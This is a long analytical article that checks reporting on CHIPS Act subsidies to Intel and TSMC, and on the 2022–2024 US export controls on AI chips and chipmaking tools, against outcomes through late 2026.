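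A much larger sum went to advanced chips. *Biden administration awards $8.5 billion for computer-chip manufacturing* (Whalen, 2024) reported in March 2024 that Intel would get up to $8.5 billion in grants and $11 billion in loans for projects in Arizona, Ohio, New Mexico and Oregon. *Biden awards Chips Act funds to Intel in Phoenix* (The Washington Post, 2024) gave Intel's estimate that its investment of more than $100 billion would create 10,000 manufacturing jobs, and noted that Biden announced the award in a swing county he had won from Donald Trump in 2020.

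Intel (2024) described that day's deal as a non-binding preliminary memorandum, so "awards" was a strong word for it. The final grant was smaller, up to $7.865 billion according to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme. By then, Intel's expected investment had shrunk to nearly $90 billion.

Intel probably stood to gain more from tax credits than from the grant. Whalen reported that the company planned to claim credits worth up to 25 percent of its $100 billion in spending. That could be as much as $25 billion, nearly three times the grant.

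Biden officials argued that the American projects would not have started without federal support, but Intel and TSMC both began building in Arizona before Biden signed the law. Intel announced its two fabs there in March 2021 and broke ground that September, and TSMC began building in Phoenix the same year. Hunt (2022) pointed out in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that Congress had already authorised a subsidy programme at the start of 2021. Both companies could therefore reasonably expect money to follow, which may have influenced them, but the timing alone cannot prove that it did.

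The factories' effect on the surrounding area is easier to see. *Welcome to Silicon Desert*, the Arizona State University Fulton Schools' summary of Whalen's article on the Phoenix boom, mentions dozens of suppliers moving to the region and two new engineering schools that would help train staff. In Malta, Belfi had complained to Whalen that few colleges taught chip manufacturing. In May 2026, Gigafact's *Is Phoenix’s “Silicon Desert” tech growth still happening?* found that Phoenix's technology sector was still expanding.

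### The factories in 2026

TSMC's Arizona project has gone further than its early critics might have expected. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first fab is increasing production of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to the company's profits. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that the fab supplies that many chips to Apple annually. The profits show that TSMC can make money in Arizona despite the cost gap Vogel described, though they don't prove that production there is as cheap as in Taiwan.

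TSMC's plans have also grown. When Whalen wrote about the Intel award, TSMC was building a $40 billion complex. By January 2025 it was a $65 billion project with a promise of $6.6 billion in federal grants, according to S&P Global (2025). In July 2026 the company added another $100 billion, which would bring its US commitment to $265 billion, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026). The money is for at least four more fabs and for advanced packaging plants, which would let TSMC finish more of its chips in the United States.

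Most of that is still to come. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, and its second is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC has made 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan for years, so the United States still depends on Taiwan for the newest chips.

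Intel's record is more mixed. Fab 52 makes laptop processors with 18A, the company's newest production process. Intel broke ground on the neighbouring Fab 62 in 2021, but the plant received its first production machines only in October 2026 and should reach mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

The Ohio project is furthest behind. In January 2022 Intel aimed to finish two fabs there in 2025, and Gelsinger said subsidies would speed up the work. Intel got the subsidies, but *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the first fab should now start operating in 2030 or 2031. Fortune (2025) attributed the delay to financial concerns, Gelsinger's departure in December 2024 and other problems. *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor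 fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) says the company still adjusts the schedule to customer demand, which a construction grant doesn't create. Intel has also underestimated demand. It cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

The government has since become a part-owner of Intel by converting some of the company's CHIPS Act money into shares, according to Scott (2026), in *U.S. Government Takes Equity Stake In Intel*. This partly answers Sanders, since taxpayers will now gain if Intel recovers. But owning shares does not by itself oblige Intel to open a factory on time, and it gives the government a financial interest in a company whose exports it regulates.

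It is harder to tell how much the American share of world production has changed. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, was still quoting 12 percent in early 2024, according to Foreign Policy's *Everyone Wants a Chip Factory*. In 2021 Gelsinger wanted to lift the share above 30 percent, while Tom Caulfield, his counterpart at GlobalFoundries, called for doubling it. Meeting either target depends on how much other countries build. Whalen's Malta story cited an industry count of 29 fabs that chipmakers would start by 2022, with six in the United States and eight each in China and Taiwan. Six of 29 is about 21 percent, so if the fabs were all of similar size and opened on time, the American share would rise slowly and stay well below 30 percent.

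## The October 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted whole classes of chips and chipmaking tools for every customer in China, whereas the earlier bans on Huawei and SMIC applied only to those companies. Whalen helped report the plan before its release, then covered the rules and Western suppliers' first reactions.

### Four days early

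On 3 October 2022, Nakashima and Whalen (2022) reported that the administration was preparing its most significant effort yet to hold back Chinese technology with military uses. They relied on several people briefed on the plan, who spoke anonymously because it had not been announced. BIS released the rules on 7 October, so readers can check the story against them.

The story was right in its main claim, that the administration would use the foreign direct product rule to stop companies anywhere from selling China certain AI and supercomputing chips without a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) included such a rule for advanced chips bound for China, another for items going into Chinese supercomputers, and a third for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Officials would review most licence applications with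 a presumption of denial.

The reporters wrote that the rules would "sweep more broadly" than the "draconian" control on Huawei. The new rule was broader in that it applied to every buyer in China, but it covered only powerful chips, while the 2020 rule covered almost any chip for Huawei, however simple.

The story's forecast for chipmaking tools was roughly right but simpler than the final rule. It said the plan would cut off American tools for chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, and it named SMIC and YMTC, China's leading memory-chip maker, among the companies that used such tools. A limit in nanometres suits SMIC's processors, but YMTC makes flash memory, which stacks storage cells in layers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) therefore gave a separate threshold for each kind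 of chip:

- **Logic chips, such as processors:** 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they use the three-dimensional transistors found in advanced chips.
- **DRAM, a computer's working memory:** 18 nanometres or less, measured as half the distance between repeated features.
- **NAND flash, used for storage:** 128 layers or more.

If a fab made chips beyond any of these thresholds, suppliers needed a licence to send it any item subject to US export controls, even an ordinary spare part. Officials would normally refuse applications to supply Chinese-owned fabs and would judge those for foreign-owned fabs in China case by case.

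Google News lists a New York Times story on the plan from the same day and a Financial Times story from the next. The New York Times also reported that many Chinese companies and institutions with supercomputers could expect sanctions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US to Soon Announce Restrictions on AI and Supercomputer Technology Exports*. That report fits the list of 28. The matching accounts made the plan more credible, though the reporters may have had the same sources. Part of the policy, the restrictions on Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips, had been public since 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

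Nakashima, Whalen and Cadell reported in *U.S. imposes tough rules to limit China's access to high-tech chips* on 7 October that the administration said the controls targeted only the technology and organisations of "greatest national security concern". Eric Sayers of Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm, had told Nakashima and Whalen that the plan was "a form of technology containment" meant to weaken China's ability to catch up. The reporters also quoted Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who had said in September that the United States should seek as large a lead as possible in key technologies. Sullivan's statement is closer to Sayers's description than to the administration's narrower one.

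### How Nvidia stayed below the threshold

The 7 October story said the chip rule covered sales to Chinese organisations engaged in AI and supercomputing. The published rule was wider, because a chip above the threshold needed a licence whatever the buyer's business. To cross the threshold, a chip had to meet two conditions:

1. Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
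2. It could exchange data with other chips, apart from working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The score accounts for bit length because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. According to Nvidia, its A100, a processor widely used to train AI models, performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992 (624 × 8). It performs 312 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Nvidia also advertises double these speeds for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros, but the rule doesn't count the higher figures.

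The A100's main link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore met both conditions and needed a licence.

The second condition mattered because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. It also gave Nvidia an easy way to comply. The company cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result to China as the A800, as Euronews (2022) reported about a month after the rules came out. Even if the A800 kept the A100's separate 64-gigabyte-per-second connection to the rest of the server, its total would be only 464 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600.

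A slower link delays a job when chips have to wait for one another's data, but it makes little difference to a job that fits on one chip. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia made a similar change to its newer H100.

Under a separate test for large systems, a supplier also needed a licence for a wider range of chips and parts if it knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer partly as a system capable of 100 petaflops, or 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second, within 41,600 cubic feet. On Nvidia's figures, it would take about 5,100 A100s to reach that speed.

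The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the A800 gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original chip test on 17 November 2023. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, whatever the speed of its link. The A800 was described as a repackaged A100, which suggests that it had the same processing power. If so, it scored 4,992 and needed a licence.

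The revision also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 if they had enough processing power for their area. BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from combining many smaller chips. For example, two chips each half the size and power of an A100 would score 2,496 apiece, below the 4,800 threshold, but together they could do the work of one A100.

In the same revision, BIS extended the licence requirement to many other countries. It was likely to approve most buyers there but refuse the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so those companies could not simply order the chips through an office abroad.

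A third round, in December 2024, restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Until then, Chinese firms could buy it in huge quantities, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. One analyst estimated that the memory accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. Huawei needed it for its Ascend processors.

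### The US persons rule and the suppliers

Export controls usually apply to goods, so a machine built in the Netherlands with little American content could fall outside US rules, and so could repairs to it. The US persons rule, which took effect on 12 October 2022, instead restricted what Americans, green-card holders and US companies could do. They now needed a licence to supply or service even uncontrolled foreign equipment if this would help a fab in China make chips beyond the thresholds.

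BIS based the rule on an existing power over Americans who support weapons programmes abroad. That power generally applied only if the person knew about the weapons. BIS argued that China's mixing of civilian and military industry made this hard to know, so it required a licence for work on advanced chips even if nobody could tell how the buyer would use them.

Nakashima and colleagues reported the rule on the day of its release, and its effects came quickly. On 17 October, Whalen reported in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that ASML had told its US employees to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customers in China "until further notice". The order came in an internal letter, which a company spokesman confirmed to her. It covered US citizens, green-card holders and foreigners living in the United States.

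ASML's order went further than the rule, applying to every Chinese customer, including makers of mature chips, while the company worked out which fabs the rule affected. Lawyers told Whalen that Western companies often suspend sales broadly after new restrictions and later resume some of them. A commenter similarly warned BIS that companies without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" with such complex rules. BIS denied that only a few experts could understand the rules, but it simplified parts of the chip test in 2023.

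BIS had expected this part of the US persons rule to produce just five extra licence applications a year. That estimate is a poor guide to the restriction's impact, because a supplier that expects a refusal may stop work without applying.

Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, initially estimated that the restrictions would cost it roughly $400 million in fourth-quarter sales. Whalen didn't report how much of that came from each rule. In *'De-Americanize'*, published in The New York Times in May 2023, Che and Liu reported that some employees with US citizenship left YMTC, three American equipment suppliers almost immediately stopped shipments and services to the company, and its plans for a large new factory fell into disarray.

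On 15 December 2022, Whalen, Nakashima and Cadell published a story about a wider ban on sales of military and surveillance technology to China. The Atlantic Council's *United States–China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) cites it.

### Two forecasts

Whalen's October story included two forecasts that readers can now check. Martijn Rasser, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the US persons rule would do more than freeze China's chipmaking abilities and "lead to a degradation over time". Willy Shih, the Harvard professor who had also advised caution about chip subsidies, warned that if China could not make advanced chips, it might produce many more simple ones, push down prices and leave Western buyers dependent on Chinese suppliers.

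Rasser's reasoning was plausible. Chipmaking machines need regular repairs and spare parts, so a fab that loses its suppliers' engineers should gradually make fewer chips or more faulty ones. YMTC's trouble in the first months was some evidence for this.

SMIC kept improving its manufacturing through 2025 but remained well behind TSMC, which is consistent with the controls having slowed its progress.

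One reason is that Chinese firms got around the controls. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American exporters and keep buying equipment. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argued that suppliers were also selling tools to Chinese firms that falsely claimed they wouldn't use them for advanced chips. Such claims are hard to disprove because many tools can make both mature and advanced chips. China never completely lost foreign support, so Rasser may still have been right about what such a loss would do.

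The evidence on Shih's forecast is more mixed. The controls deliberately allowed sales of less advanced tools, so Chinese firms could keep expanding production of mature chips. In December 2025, after a year-long investigation, the US Trade Representative concluded that China's policies on these chips unfairly burdened American commerce, and scheduled a tariff increase for June 2027. The US government therefore took seriously the danger Shih had described.

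But that finding doesn't show that the export controls caused the expansion. Beijing's ambitions predated the controls, so Chinese firms would probably have built many of these factories anyway. SMIC's 2025 profit was about 7 percent of its revenue, which doesn't suggest that prices had collapsed, though the figure includes advanced chips. Shih was right about the direction of China's investment, but it's unclear how much the controls contributed.

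### Why Washington needed the Dutch and the Japanese

American officials knew that foreign toolmakers could undermine the new rules. A senior official told Nakashima and colleagues that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". William Reinsch, a Commerce official in the Clinton administration, said that restricting American companies too much would leave them with less money to invest in new technology.

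The Netherlands and Japan mattered most. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, and it also sells the older deep ultraviolet machines that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips. In Japan, Nikon also makes lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron makes other chipmaking tools. If these companies took over the sales that American toolmakers had to give up, the Americans would lose a large market with little effect on China. The US persons rule did not solve this problem, because ASML could still send Dutch engineers.

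The United States nevertheless acted before Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". Washington could do a lot of damage alone in the short term, but the policy might have failed badly if Japan and the Netherlands had supplied China with what American companies no longer could.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement on 27 January 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023), it would extend some of the October controls on advanced chipmaking machinery to companies such as ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The governments did not plan to announce the agreement publicly, and the White House declined to say whether there was a deal. ASML said it did not know any details.

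ThePrint reported that the Dutch measures were due to take effect on 1 September 2023. Toolmakers would need a licence to export certain advanced equipment. The Dutch government did not name China and said the rules would affect only a few companies and models. ASML left its financial forecasts unchanged, so it apparently expected little immediate damage.

The agreement also left ASML able to service some machines it had already sold to China. In April 2024 the Biden administration was still pressing the Dutch to end that servicing, according to Fortune (2024). This helps explain why Rasser's forecast failed. His argument depended on Chinese fabs losing outside support, but the US persons rule removed only American support.

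In December 2024 the administration put more pressure on its allies by widening the foreign direct product rule. The rule could now cover any foreign chipmaking tool containing even one chip made with American equipment, as almost all did. Dutch and Japanese companies could avoid the rule when exporting from home, provided their governments had equivalent controls, but it would apply if ASML moved production to a country without such controls. CSIS points out that this gave the company less reason to leave the Netherlands, as it had threatened to do earlier that year.

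The US still wanted other countries to tighten their export controls. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that they must not undermine American rules by "backfilling", or selling what US companies could not. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* that Kessler threatened unilateral action if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not comply.

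### The controls in late 2026

American policy on chips has since moved away from the 2022 approach, though some lawmakers are trying to tighten the controls on tools. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor, which is far more powerful than the A100, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. An application to sell the H200 to China would have faced a presumption of denial under the earlier rules, so this was a larger concession than approving the weaker H20 that August.

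In January 2026 the House advanced a bill that would give Congress more oversight of AI chip exports, according to BTW Media. Two months later the Commerce Department withdrew a proposed rule on those exports, which left companies less certain about what would come next.

A bipartisan bill in the House Foreign Affairs Committee would expand US controls on chipmaking tools and push allied governments to match them, according to CSET's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026), which summarizes an April Washington Post article. The bill's supporters were still trying to solve the problem that officials had described to Whalen and her colleagues in 2022.

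Smuggling is a problem under either approach. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relies heavily on companies to check their customers. But a seller that follows the rules can still lose track of its products, because a buyer in a permitted country can resell them to someone in China. American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.
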